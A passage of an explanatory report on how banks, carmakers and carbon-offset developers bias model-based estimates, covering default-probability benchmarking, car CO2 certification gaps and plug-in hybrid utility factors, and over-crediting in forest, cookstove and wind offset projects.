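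Lenders with different information can also be expected to disagree somewhat. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links differences in PDs for the same loan to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. Loans on which lenders disagreed more for these reasons had higher initial interest rates, so the disagreement seems to contain information about risk.

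### Benchmarking by supervisors

Supervisors can give every bank the same list of borrowers and ask for its estimates. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this in 2011 for governments, banks and large companies, and the Basel Committee used the method in its 2013 study of differences in risk weights. Plosser and Santos note that banks' estimates in the British exercise differed for both probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD). Because every bank rated the same borrowers, differences in their actual lending couldn't explain the gaps.

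The method works only for borrowers that most banks know well enough to rate. These are mostly governments and large institutions, which rarely default, so the supervisor can't easily check which banks were right. The method leaves out the small private companies where banks have the most discretion. Banks also know that the supervisor will compare their answers, and they don't have to hold capital against a hypothetical loan, so their answers may differ from the estimates they use for real loans.

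Real portfolios avoid these problems, but some of the differences between them are legitimate. GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA* reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that sets technical standards for banks, could explain half of the variation in risk-weighted assets by differences in balance sheets and regulation, not in how banks model risk. This is the best evidence in the banks' favour. The other half is an upper limit on gaming and probably well above the true amount, because two banks with similar balance sheets can still have borrowers of different quality.

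The latest benchmarking report, EBA (2026), uses the real portfolios of 99 institutions at the end of 2024. For every type of loan shown, the average PD was higher than the average default rate over the previous ten years, whereas the German study found the opposite for 2008 to 2012. Banks whose borrowers had defaulted more often generally reported higher PDs, but the PDs of banks with quite different default records overlapped widely. The EBA concludes that differences in risk alone don't seem to justify the spread in PDs. It suggests that some of the spread may arise because banks use different lengths of data, safety margins and methods.

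National and European supervisors also assessed each bank's estimates. They considered almost half of them adequate. In several types of portfolio, they judged about 10% to 13% of estimates to be too low without good reason, while they rarely judged more than 5% to be too high without good reason. Honest errors should be more evenly split between the two. But EU law requires supervisors to act when a bank underestimates its capital needs, so they may look harder for estimates that are too low.

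The EBA's data also allow a comparison with the PDs that banks estimate for their published accounts. In most cases these were lower than the PDs the banks used for capital, and about a quarter were higher. This counts against the idea that banks routinely give supervisors their lowest estimates. The comparison isn't neutral, though, because a low PD in the accounts increases reported profit, and the capital rules require safety margins that the accounting rules don't.

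### When banks agree on the wrong number

If one bank gives a company a PD of 0.4% and another gives it 0.6%, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, and both could be wrong if, for example, the true figure is 1%. If both banks report 0.4%, the comparison shows no problem, even if that estimate is wrong.

This problem particularly affects the syndicated-loan study, because its benchmark comes from the banks themselves. On average only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, so the median was often the midpoint between two estimates. If every bank understated its PDs by 20%, the median would also fall by 20%, and the study would find no bias. Behn and colleagues could detect a general understatement only because they also had default records.

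Benchmarking may encourage shared errors. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank whose PDs will be compared with others' may report what it thinks the other banks believe instead of its own view. In the EBA's data, the range of banks' average corporate PDs, leaving out the most extreme banks, narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The estimates may have become more accurate or only more similar. Supervisors can check this against default records where defaults are common, but for loans to governments and the largest companies, they may have to wait decades for enough defaults.

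## Comparing certified vehicle emissions with emissions on the road

Drivers can check a car's fuel use over a few visits to a filling station, which is much quicker than checking a bank's estimate of the probability of default (PD). Burning a litre of petrol always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide (CO2), so anyone who knows how much fuel a car used and how far it went can calculate its emissions per kilometre. Researchers can then compare the result with the official figure from the type-approval test.

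The European Union sets each carmaker a target for the average CO2 emissions of its new cars, measured by the official figures. A maker that misses its target pays €95 for every gram per kilometre above it, multiplied by the number of cars it registers that year. For a maker that registers a million cars, each gram per kilometre above the target costs €95 million.

### How the laboratory test depends on a model

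In the laboratory, the car drives on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. The rollers simulate the resistance of the air and the road, and the laboratory sets that resistance using the carmaker's figures.

The maker measures the resistance in a coast-down run. A driver takes the car to high speed on a flat track, shifts into neutral and lets it roll, while instruments record how long it takes to slow down. Engineers then fit the results to a curve:

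F(v) = f₀ + f₁v + f₂v²

Here F is the force that slows the car at speed v. Of the coast-down coefficients, f₀ mostly reflects the tyres' rolling resistance, f₁ is usually small, and f₂ mostly reflects air resistance.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car takes 8.3 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 km/h. It loses 0.33 metres per second every second, so the force slowing it at about 100 km/h is 1,500 × 0.33, or about 500 newtons. If it takes 17.5 seconds to slow from 55 to 45 km/h, the force at about 50 km/h is 238 newtons. With f₁ at zero, these two results give an f₀ of 150 and an f₂ of 0.035. The laboratory programs the rollers to resist with the matching force at each speed, such as 500 newtons at 100 km/h and 238 at 50 km/h.

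If the maker's coefficients are 10% too low, the car needs 10% less energy to hold a steady speed on the rollers. The certified figure can then be too low even if the laboratory measures the exhaust without error.

### What the old European test allowed

Until 2017 the EU used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a gentle test with long stops and slow acceleration. Its rules allowed carmakers to choose among many assumptions.

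| Choice | What the rules allowed | Why it lowered the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres for the coast-down | Part-worn tyres | Worn tread rolls more easily |
| Test mass | A car without optional equipment, rounded to weight classes about 110 kg apart | The engine has less mass to accelerate |
| Laboratory temperature | 20 to 30°C | Warm oil causes less friction |
| Battery | A full charge at the start, with no correction for the charge used | The engine spends less fuel on generating electricity |
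| Driving | Up to 2 km/h above or below the prescribed speed | The driver can accelerate more gently |
| Declared figure | Up to 4% below the measured one | The maker files the lower number |

In the example above, tyres that reduce f₀ by 10% would lower the force by 6% at 50 km/h and by 3% at 100 km/h. The 4% allowance on the declared figure then adds to this effect, as the storage-tank operator's five lenient options added to one another.

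The EU began replacing the NEDC in September 2017 with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has higher speeds and stricter rules on tyres, mass and battery charge. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) puts WLTP figures for combustion cars about 21% above NEDC figures on average. Part of that increase comes from faster driving in the test, so it doesn't measure how much the old allowances lowered NEDC figures.

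### When favourable choices became a breach

Hyundai and its affiliate Kia went beyond choices of this kind in the United States. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated tests on some of their cars and measured lower fuel economy than the companies had reported. The companies blamed errors in their coast-down procedure. That November they lowered the figures for about 900,000 cars, mostly by one or two miles per gallon, and offered to compensate the owners.

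In its later complaint, the US government alleged that the companies had run many coast-downs and used the favourable results instead of the average, in some cases relying mainly on runs in which a tailwind helped the car. In 2014 the companies agreed to a $100 million civil penalty for almost 1.2 million vehicles and gave up emission credits that the government valued at more than $200 million.

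On this account, the companies didn't have to invent any measurements. A maker may fit an easy-rolling tyre within the specification, but if it runs 20 coast-downs and reports the best five, it misstates what it measured. The case therefore falls between gaming and outright falsification, such as Volkswagen's defeat device, software that recognised the laboratory test and changed how the engine ran. The companies' misstatement was much easier to prove than a biased probability of default, because the EPA could repeat the coast-down and measure the result itself, and civil liability under the Clean Air Act didn't require proof that anyone had meant to cheat.

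### The gap between the laboratory and the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, has published reports on the difference between official and real fuel use since 2012. Most of the reports rely on Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their mileage and fuel. The ICCT measures the gap as the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official figure.

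*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the latest report in the series, puts the gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. Some gap is inevitable, because drivers use air conditioning, carry luggage and sit in traffic. But these factors can't plausibly have changed enough in 15 years to explain the increase.

In 2018, carmakers were selling some models with NEDC certificates and others with WLTP certificates. The ICCT found a gap between certified and on-road emissions of 33% for the first group and 8% for the second. Both groups drove on the same roads in the same years, so most of the 33% must have come from the NEDC test and how carmakers used it. This is a rough estimate because the two groups contained different models.

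The gap then started to grow again. ICCT (2024) put it at 14.1% for 2022 cars. Díaz and colleagues later changed some conversion factors and data filters and got 11% to 12% for cars from 2021 to 2023, but the gap still grew over those years.

Díaz and colleagues mainly used data from meters that the EU has required in new cars with engines since 2021. The meters record lifetime fuel use and distance. After removing incomplete, implausible and duplicate records, they had readings from 7.8 million cars. For combustion cars, including hybrids that can't be plugged in, the gap was 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. These figures are higher than the website's, probably because its users mostly drive private cars, while the meters also cover company cars.

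Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions of new cars other than zero-emission ones fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while those cars' emissions on the road fell by 1%. The 18% gap would matter less if it had stayed constant, because official and road emissions would then have fallen by the same percentage. With electric cars included, official emissions fell by 28% and road emissions by 15%, so almost all the real improvement came from electric cars. Part of the 16% fall reflects the growing number of plug-in hybrids, whose official figures have a separate problem.

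### Gaming and real improvement

The gap could also grow because of honest engineering. A system that switches off the engine when the car stops does save fuel, but it saves a larger share in the laboratory than on a motorway, because the car stood still for about a quarter of the NEDC test.

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compares official fuel consumption figures with the fuel that Dutch drivers bought on company fuel cards. If a model's consumption falls by 2 litres per 100 km officially but by 0.7 litres on the road, 0.7 litres of the improvement is real and the other 1.3 litres, or 65%, is false. Many people drove the same model and each filled up many times, so Reynaert and Sallee could separate differences between vehicles from differences between drivers.

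*Who benefits when firms game corrective policies*, a Cato Institute summary, reports that the average gap between certified and on-road emissions exceeded 50% for 2014 models, and that about 65% of the apparent gains in fuel economy since the EU introduced its CO2 policy were false. Reynaert and Sallee interpret the rise in the gap as gaming, and the timing supports this. However, their method counts any saving that appears only in the laboratory as false, so the 65% includes gains from technology that happened to suit the test.

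Reynaert and Sallee also asked who gained from gaming the test. Suppose a maker can meet its target with a technology that adds €1,000 to the price of a car and saves the buyer €700 in fuel. If the maker games the test and competition keeps the price down, the buyer pays €700 more for fuel but €1,000 less for the car. But a buyer who believes the official figure may choose the wrong car. In simulations over a wide range of assumptions, they found that the lower prices outweighed the harm from bad information, so buyers gained on balance even when they believed the false figures. This result depends on an economic model of the car market, so it is less certain than the gap between certified and on-road emissions.

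The loss falls on everyone affected by the extra emissions. Car buyers as a group therefore had little reason to complain about gaming, and regulators couldn't count on them to expose it. With CO2 valued at $40 per tonne, the loss extrapolated to all of Europe came to $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

### When carmakers gained from a higher figure

For a short time, carmakers had an incentive to certify higher emissions instead of lower ones. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from the industry's average WLTP emissions in 2021. Until 2021, it judged carmakers by figures converted to the old test. A high WLTP figure therefore did a carmaker little harm at first and would make the later targets easier to meet.

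In July 2018 the European Commission said that carmakers were declaring WLTP emissions figures that averaged 4.5% higher than their own measurements. It also had evidence of tests run with the stop-start system switched off or started with a flat battery, both of which increase fuel use. Under the earlier NEDC test, carmakers had wanted the battery full.

If a fleet's measured emissions are 120 g/km, a 15% cut gives a target of 102 g/km. If every maker declares emissions 4.5% higher than measured, the starting point becomes 125.4 g/km and the target 106.6 g/km. The 4.6 g/km difference would save makers about €436 per car in fines. The EU responded by basing the starting point on measured emissions instead of declared ones.

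The bias changed direction when the incentive did, which is better evidence of motive than the gap between certified and on-road emissions. Carelessness or a badly designed test might explain figures that are always too low, but neither readily explains the change. A regulator that had looked only for low figures would have missed it.

### The assumed share of electric driving

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the grid and an engine for longer trips. Its emissions depend mainly on how often the owner charges it, which no laboratory can measure. The test therefore measures emissions once while the battery is running down and once after it is empty. It combines the two with a utility factor, the share of distance that the rules assume the car drives in the first mode:

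Official CO2 = UF × (emissions while the battery runs down) + (1 − UF) × (emissions once it is empty)

The regulator, not the carmaker, sets the utility factor. Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, give the EU formula:

UF = 1 − exp[ −Σ cᵢ (x / d)ⁱ ], with i running from 1 to 10

Here x is the distance the car covers before the battery is empty, the ten constants cᵢ are fixed (the first is 26.25), and d is a scaling distance. A larger d lowers the assumed share of electric driving.

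For example, a car might have a range of 80 km, emitting nothing while its battery runs down and 150 g/km afterwards. With the original d of 800 km, x/d is 0.1 and the sum is 2.00. The utility factor is 1 − e⁻²·⁰⁰, or 86%, so the official figure is about 14% of 150, or 20 g/km. The table repeats the calculation for other values of d. The last column gives the average gap that Plötz and colleagues calculated for cars on the road.

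| Rule | d | Assumed share | Official CO2 in the example | Average gap for real cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 km | 86% | 20 g/km | over 300% |
| From 2025 | 2,200 km | 59% | 62 g/km | about 100% |
| Planned for 2027 | 4,260 km | 38% | 93 g/km | about 40% |
| Value that would match the gap of ordinary cars | about 7,200 km | 25% | 113 g/km | about 20% |

Official emissions more than quadruple from the first row to the third, although the car and its owner are the same. Under the original factor, a bigger battery with a range of 120 km would have cut the car's official emissions from 20 to 11 g/km, even if the owner never charged it.

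Plötz and colleagues used meter readings from about 980,000 plug-in hybrids and found that the cars drove only about a quarter of their distance with the engine off. Infrequent charging explains much of the gap between certified and on-road emissions but not all of it, because the engine also runs at times while the battery is running down. The test counts the battery as running down until its net energy change over a whole test cycle falls below 4% of the energy the cycle requires, so the engine may already be supplying much of the energy by then. On the road, cars used an average of 2.8 litres of fuel per 100 km while the battery was running down. More frequent charging would therefore reduce emissions less than the formula implies.

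### What the fuel meters found and what the EU did next

The European Commission's first analysis of the meter readings covered cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official figures and diesels 18.1% more, while plug-in hybrids emitted 3.5 times their official figures. The Commission had expected a gap of about 16% for combustion cars. The sample contained too many heavy cars, which may have biased the result.

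Díaz and colleagues found that the gap for plug-in hybrids has since grown, from 265% for 2021 cars to 401% for 2023 cars. The European Environment Agency published another year of data in September 2026, in *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans*. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed the data in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. It found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in the test, while combustion cars emitted 169 g/km on the road. Plug-in hybrids' road emissions had risen from 138 g/km a year earlier, while their test emissions had fallen from 28 g/km.

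EU law already provided a remedy by scheduling increases in d for 2025 and 2027. Carmakers lobbied against the second increase, including in a letter to the Commission's president, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). Tuoi Tre News reported in *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) that on 28 November 2026, the day before the next update was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until 1 January 2030. The freeze would apply retroactively from 29 November, and only to cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. EU governments or the European Parliament can still object. From 2030, the Commission would regularly update the factor using road data.

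The Commission argues that the delay gives carmakers time to invest and encourages longer electric ranges. A longer range lets owners make more trips on electricity, but only if they charge their cars. Plötz and colleagues estimated that keeping the 2025 factor and dropping the 2027 step would add 7 million tonnes of emissions in Germany by 2045. The proposed freeze should add less, because it is temporary and leaves out shorter-range cars.

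Carmakers have no choice about the utility factor formula, so a carmaker that benefits from it isn't gaming the test in the sense used for banks. The regulator knew its assumption was wrong, had the data to correct it, and delayed the correction after the industry asked it to. Colliard's argument that a national supervisor may choose to tolerate biased models applies here too, although the regulator wrote this assumption itself.

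EU law also requires the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could adjust each maker's results from 2030 if the gap between its certified and on-road emissions grows. Makers would then lose the benefit of any new gaming, whatever method they used. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* reported in November 2026 that a parliamentary committee had voted to lower the 2035 target for cars from a 100% cut to 87.5%, with a vote of the full Parliament expected in December.

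Any such correction would depend on the meters, and carmakers collect most of the readings, wirelessly or when a car comes in for service. In the first year, most makers supplied usable data for less than 5% of their new cars. If fines depended on the readings, a maker would have a reason to report those from its economical cars and leave out the rest. Member states have therefore also had to collect readings at roadworthiness inspections since May 2023. The European Environment Agency reports that its latest data cover 9.9 million cars and vans and come from 58 makers and 22 member states. Regulators can increasingly compare the makers' readings with an independent set.

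### Trucks and models written by the regulator

Truck makers build too many combinations of engine, gearbox, axle and cab to test them all on rollers, so regulators simulate them with programs they write themselves. The European Commission's program is the Vehicle Energy Consumption Calculation Tool (VECTO), and the EPA's is the Greenhouse Gas Emissions Model (GEM).

The truck maker or its suppliers measure the parts for VECTO under set procedures. They record how much fuel the engine burns at each speed and load, how much energy the gearbox and axles waste, the rolling resistance of the tyres and the air resistance of the cab. VECTO then simulates the truck driving standard routes with standard loads and calculates its fuel use and CO2 emissions. If the maker doesn't measure a part, VECTO uses an unfavourable standard value, which gives the maker a reason to measure it.

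A truck maker can't choose the route, the load or the equations, and two makers with identical parts get identical results. Truck makers therefore have much less freedom than banks that design their own models. But the maker still supplies the inputs, and understating air resistance lowers the result, just as understating resistance in a coast-down test does for a car. EU rules therefore also require road tests of finished trucks, which inspectors can compare with the simulation. The regulator's program can also be wrong, and any error would affect every truck, much as the error in the utility factor affects plug-in hybrids.

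VECTO remains in use, but the United States has moved away from regulating vehicles' CO2 emissions. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks, including the truck standards for which it had written GEM. Congress had already cut the fines for missing the separate fuel-economy standards for cars to zero in 2025. American carmakers now have much less to gain from regulators by understating fuel use, although a good figure on the window label still helps them sell cars.

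## Testing carbon-offset baselines against comparable land and households

An offset project's baseline is the developer's estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. The developer earns one credit for each tonne of CO2 by which actual emissions fall below the baseline. No instrument can check this estimate the way a fuel meter can check a car's official fuel-consumption figure.

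Suppose a developer protects 10,000 hectares of forest that store the equivalent of 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare. Under its baseline, people would otherwise clear 2% of the forest a year, or 200 hectares. With the project in place, they clear 0.5%, or 50 hectares. The developer therefore claims to have saved 150 hectares and earns 60,000 credits. But if similar forest without a project lost 0.8%, the project really saved 30 hectares, worth 12,000 credits. The other 48,000 credits aren't additional, meaning that the emissions they cover would not have occurred even without the money from credits.

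Credits depend on the difference between two small rates, so an error in the baseline causes a proportionally larger error in the credits. In this example, raising the baseline by a quarter, from 0.8% to 1.0%, raises the credits by two-thirds, from 12,000 to 20,000. Anyone checking the project faces the same problem, because a small error in the rate for comparable forest also greatly changes the result.

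### What the developer chooses

A developer usually starts from a reference region, an area whose past forest clearing is used to predict clearing in the project area. The developer picks a historical period, fits a model to the clearing in that period, uses the model to forecast future clearing, and multiplies the forecast by the carbon stored in each hectare. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods that the first forest projects used under Verra, the American non-profit that runs the largest carbon-credit registry.

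| Verra method | How closely the reference region had to match the project's exposure to causes of deforestation | Permitted forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| VM0006 | Within 10% | Regression or historical average |
| VM0007 | Within 20% | Linear or curved trend, historical average or population growth |
| VM0009 | No set requirement | S-shaped trend |
| VM0015 | Within 10% | Linear or curved trend, historical average or simulation |

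The historical period used to set a baseline can matter as much as the method. Brazil's government cracked down on forest clearing after 2004, and forest loss fell sharply until 2012. Projects in the Brazilian Amazon had set their baselines using the high rates before 2004, so they could earn credits for reductions the government had achieved.

Developers also estimate how much carbon the forest holds. Bomfim and others found that 12 projects' estimates were 23% to 30% higher than values from the scientific literature, according to Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. Another choice is how much to deduct for leakage, the clearing that a project pushes elsewhere. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*,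 cite a review of 75 projects that deducted an average of 2.6% for displaced activities and 4.4% for effects on timber and farm markets. Research on the forest sector puts average leakage at about 40%, though experts disagree about how to measure it.

An auditor is supposed to catch unreasonable choices. But the developer hires and pays the auditor, from a list of firms approved by the registry, much as factories in Gujarat hired the auditors who invented their pollution readings. Verra also charges a fee for each credit it issues. Even an independent auditor would have limited power, because the rules allow a developer to pick the most generous approved method. Some audits have accepted very poor forecasts. West and his co-authors report how well nine projects' models reproduced past deforestation, on a scale where 100% is an exact match. The best scored 11.7%, and three scored below 1%.

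### Building a substitute for the missing forest

After a project has run for some years, researchers can compare its forest with similar forest that had no project. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) did this in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, using synthetic control, which combines several pieces of land into one artificial comparison.

Suppose the forest in the example lost 0.7% a year before the project began, while one unprotected plot lost 1.0% and another 0.5%. A mixture of 40% of the first plot and 60% of the second also lost 0.7%, so the researcher uses it as the substitute. After the project starts, the first plot loses 1.1% a year and the second 0.6%. The mixture therefore loses 0.8%, which becomes the estimate of what the forest would have lost without the project. Unlike the developer's baseline, this estimate reflects a new law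 or a fall in beef prices, if the change affects all the plots alike.

The study began with 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. Some had several sites, and West and colleagues dropped the sites for which they couldn't build a good substitute, which left 26. According to the preprint, only six showed evidence of less deforestation than their substitutes, and none of the six was in Africa. For the 18 projects with enough information about their baselines, the developers had forecast 89 million credits by 2020. The comparison supported 5.5 million, or 6.2%.

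West and colleagues offer three explanations for the inflated baselines. Developers may have honestly expected high past rates of deforestation to continue when they instead fell. The rules usually fixed a baseline for ten years, so it couldn't reflect changing conditions. Or developers may have inflated the baseline to sell more credits. The first two would be errors rather than gaming, but the comparison can't distinguish among the three.

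An earlier study by West and others (2020) compared 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon with synthetic controls. Only one project's baseline followed a trend similar to that of its control. That project was on the land of the Suruí people, whose knowledge of the area had gone into a properly tested model. Despite its sound baseline, the project later collapsed as illegal miners and ranchers moved in.

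### The dispute over the comparison land

The model used to check the baselines also relies on assumptions that could reasonably have been different, and the industry attacked them. Verra called the two West studies "patently unreliable", partly because, it said, they matched land on a few superficial physical features. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues made the most detailed case in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023). Five of the 11 authors worked for Space Intelligence, which supplies data for such projects, and another was an unpaid adviser to Verra. These ties are a reason to check their arguments, several of which are good.

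Errors in satellite maps can make a project seem to have saved less forest than it did. If a map detects a share D of real clearing and wrongly marks a share E of intact forest as cleared, the measured saving equals the true saving multiplied by (D − E), provided the error rates are the same in the project and comparison areas. For wet tropical forest, the map's makers put D at 0.83 and E at 0.002, so a project that saved 100 hectares would seem to have saved 83. In dry African woodland, another study's figures were 0.19 and 0.08, so the same project would seem to have saved 11.

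Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors. West and colleagues had compared real savings with the number of credits developers forecast, rather than the smaller number the registry issued, and had understated the carbon saved per hectare. Correcting both errors raises the share of credits backed by real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%. Also allowing for the satellite errors in wet forest would bring it to about 12%, still leaving most credits unsupported.

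Poorly matched comparison land could distort the result far more. One project in the Democratic Republic of Congo protected dense rainforest that a logging company had permission to cut. It was compared with a combination of four plots. Three were in savanna woodland, the fourth was more than 600 km away, and none was in a logging concession. If the company would have logged the forest without the project, these plots are a poor guide to what the project prevented.

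Mitchard and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the step in which West and colleagues had narrowed the candidate plots to those with similar deforestation in the surrounding land. The result changed direction for seven projects. One Colombian project went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its substitute to losing 2,500 hectares more. Mitchard and colleagues also applied two stricter tests of how well the substitutes had tracked the projects before the projects started, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one.

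Donofrio (2023), in *Top scientists issue rebuttal to West et al paper*, announced that the critics had submitted their rebuttal to *Science*, which had published the study, and called for the study's retraction or major revision. West and his co-authors have since conceded part of the methodological point, accepting in the 2025 article that such estimates can be sensitive to the researcher's choices and that no single method is definitive. They still conclude that very few credits from avoided deforestation represent a tonne of CO2.

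Other researchers' results suggest how much the estimate depends on the method. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, by Guizar-Coutiño and others, matched small squares of forest inside 40 projects with similar squares outside. (REDD+ is the usual name for schemes that pay for avoided deforestation.) Deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects, though the reduction was small in absolute terms. Probst and colleagues compared these findings with those of the West studies for 26 projects that both teams had assessed. The West studies implied that 10.5% of the credits were real, and the matched squares implied 18.5%. The correlation between the teams' results for individual projects was only 0.4. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident that the group as a whole had received too many credits, but still have little basis for penalising a particular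 project.

### Testing the industry's objections

Swinfield and colleagues, who include West, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 had reduced deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio was about 4. Several of the evaluations share authors or satellite data, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests.

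Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection that global satellite maps miss clearing that developers' own maps detect. In 36 project areas, the European Union's map of tropical forest showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% on the developers' maps, so the objection failed for this map. West and colleagues had used a different map in 2023, so the test doesn't validate their original figures, but it does show that the gap appears with better data. Developers seldom reported clearing in their reference regions, so Swinfield and colleagues couldn't repeat the test there.

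A harder objection is that researchers miss local threats, such as a land dispute or an approaching logging company. If developers choose threatened forest, comparing it with unthreatened land will make their projects look less effective than they were. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong such a hidden threat would have to be to explain the apparent over-crediting.

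The reasoning comes from the debate about smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a shared genetic tendency might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and others replied that smokers had nine times the risk of nonsmokers, so the tendency would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference. For forests, the strongest known influence was travel time to the nearest town, which affects both where people clear trees and where developers set up projects.

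Developers of 23 projects with usable records claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the new estimates supported. The estimates matched or exceeded the claims of five projects. A hidden factor as strong as travel time could explain the difference for five more, but even a factor three times as strong would leave six projects with inflated claims. Nobody has identified a factor that strong, so hidden factors probably explain some projects' results but not the general pattern.

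### Where the excess credits came from

Swinfield and colleagues had enough data on 17 projects to replace the parts of the independent estimate, one at a time, with the developers' own.

| Estimate | Median forest saved per year |
|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18% |
| Using developers' figures for clearing inside the project | 0.20% |
| Also using developers' reference regions | 0.64% |
| Also allowing for how little clearing developers' maps record | 0.35% |
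| Developers' certified claim | 0.95% |

The reference regions raised the estimate by 0.44 percentage points. The last step, from 0.35% to 0.95%, is the remainder, which is attributed to the developers' forecasting models. This breakdown is rough because, with only 17 projects, most of the steps were too uncertain to distinguish from chance, and the fourth row depends on an assumption about the maps.

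A developer can choose a biased reference region without meaning to. One Peruvian project used the land immediately outside its boundary, which was on average about 14 hours' travel from the nearest health care, compared with 26 hours for the project area. Trees covered 78% of the reference region and 95% of the project area. Developers tend to protect remote forest, so neighbouring land is often easier to reach and more exposed to clearing.

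The choice of method is better evidence of gaming. For most projects, the method used to calculate the credits greatly overestimated avoided deforestation, but another approved method, or the same method with different settings, could have given a more credible figure. In four projects, for example, the method VM0006 gave results that were not significantly different from the independent estimates. Swinfield and colleagues also cite earlier research that found developers tended to select the approved methods that gave higher estimates. An honest developer with no view about methods should have chosen those that gave lower estimates about as often.

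### Choosing the land when the regulator sets the baseline

California's offset programme sets the baseline itself instead of leaving it to developers. It credits forest owners who store more carbon than an average for their region and forest type. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, found that the credits' climate benefits fell far short of what the programme claimed.

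A baseline set at the regional average can be accurate and still lead to over-crediting, because owners choose whether to join. Suppose half of a region is damp coastal forest that stores 600 tonnes of CO2 per hectare, and the other half is dry inland forest that stores 200, so the baseline is 400. A coastal owner who never meant to cut down any trees can enrol and earn 200 credits per hectare for doing nothing, while an inland owner has no reason to join. Economists call this adverse selection, and according to Probst and colleagues, it caused the over-crediting that Badgley and colleagues found across 72 projects.

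Probst and colleagues also reviewed a study by Stapp and others, which followed 90 US projects under the same rules. Owners of the enrolled land had already been cutting less timber than average for decades. Over the first five years, the projects made no significant difference to harvests overall, although investment companies cut less and other owners cut more. The central baseline stopped owners from writing the model themselves, but they could still choose whether to apply it to their land.

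### Stoves and wind farms

Cookstove developers earn credits by giving households stoves that burn less wood. To calculate the saving, developers estimate what share of households use the stove, how much wood it saves, and what share of that wood comes from trees that won't grow back, then multiply the three figures. Suppose a developer claims that 90% of households use the stove, that each saves 2 tonnes of wood a year, and that 80% of the wood is non-renewable. The claimed saving is 1.44 tonnes a year per stove. If the true figures are 60%, 1 tonne and 40%, the saving is 0.24 tonnes, a sixth of the claim, although no input was wrong by more than a factor of two.

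Gill-Wiehl and others recalculated the credits of 51 cookstove projects with values from published research. Probst and colleagues report that the projects had probably achieved only 10.9% of the reductions they claimed. Most of the methods relied on occasional surveys, in which people may give the answer the developer wants. A method that metered stove or fuel use had the lowest risk of over-crediting.

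Researchers can also run randomised trials with stoves, which would be very hard with forests. As part of an approved offset project, Aung and others gave efficient stoves to 96 randomly chosen households out of 187 in India. The households with new stoves didn't burn significantly less wood than the others, and 40% of those with new stoves kept using the old one as well. This trial needed no modelled comparison, but it covered only one project.

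The usual doubt about wind farms is whether credits influenced the decision to build. Chan and Huenteler found no significant evidence that Chinese wind farms with credits were less profitable than those built without credits. Electricity sales brought in far more than credit sales, so the credits probably seldom decided whether an investor went ahead.

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had issued about a fifth of all credits to date.

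| Project type | Share of credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% |
| Cookstoves | 11% |
| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destruction of HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% |
| All | Under 16% |

The two zeros may hide small effects, because Probst and colleagues entered zero wherever a study had found no statistically significant effect, and a study can easily miss a small one. This makes the overall share somewhat too low. But many of the studies ignored leakage or the chance that a protected forest later burns, which would make the share too high.

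In theory, standard accounting can also miss real reductions. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) considers turbines that investors would have built anyway. If the price of credits rises, their operators may shorten maintenance breaks to generate more power, but standard accounting leaves out the resulting reductions because it treats the whole turbine as non-additional. The extra power is presumably small next to the turbine's total output, all of which earns credits.

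### Credits that rewarded making more waste gas

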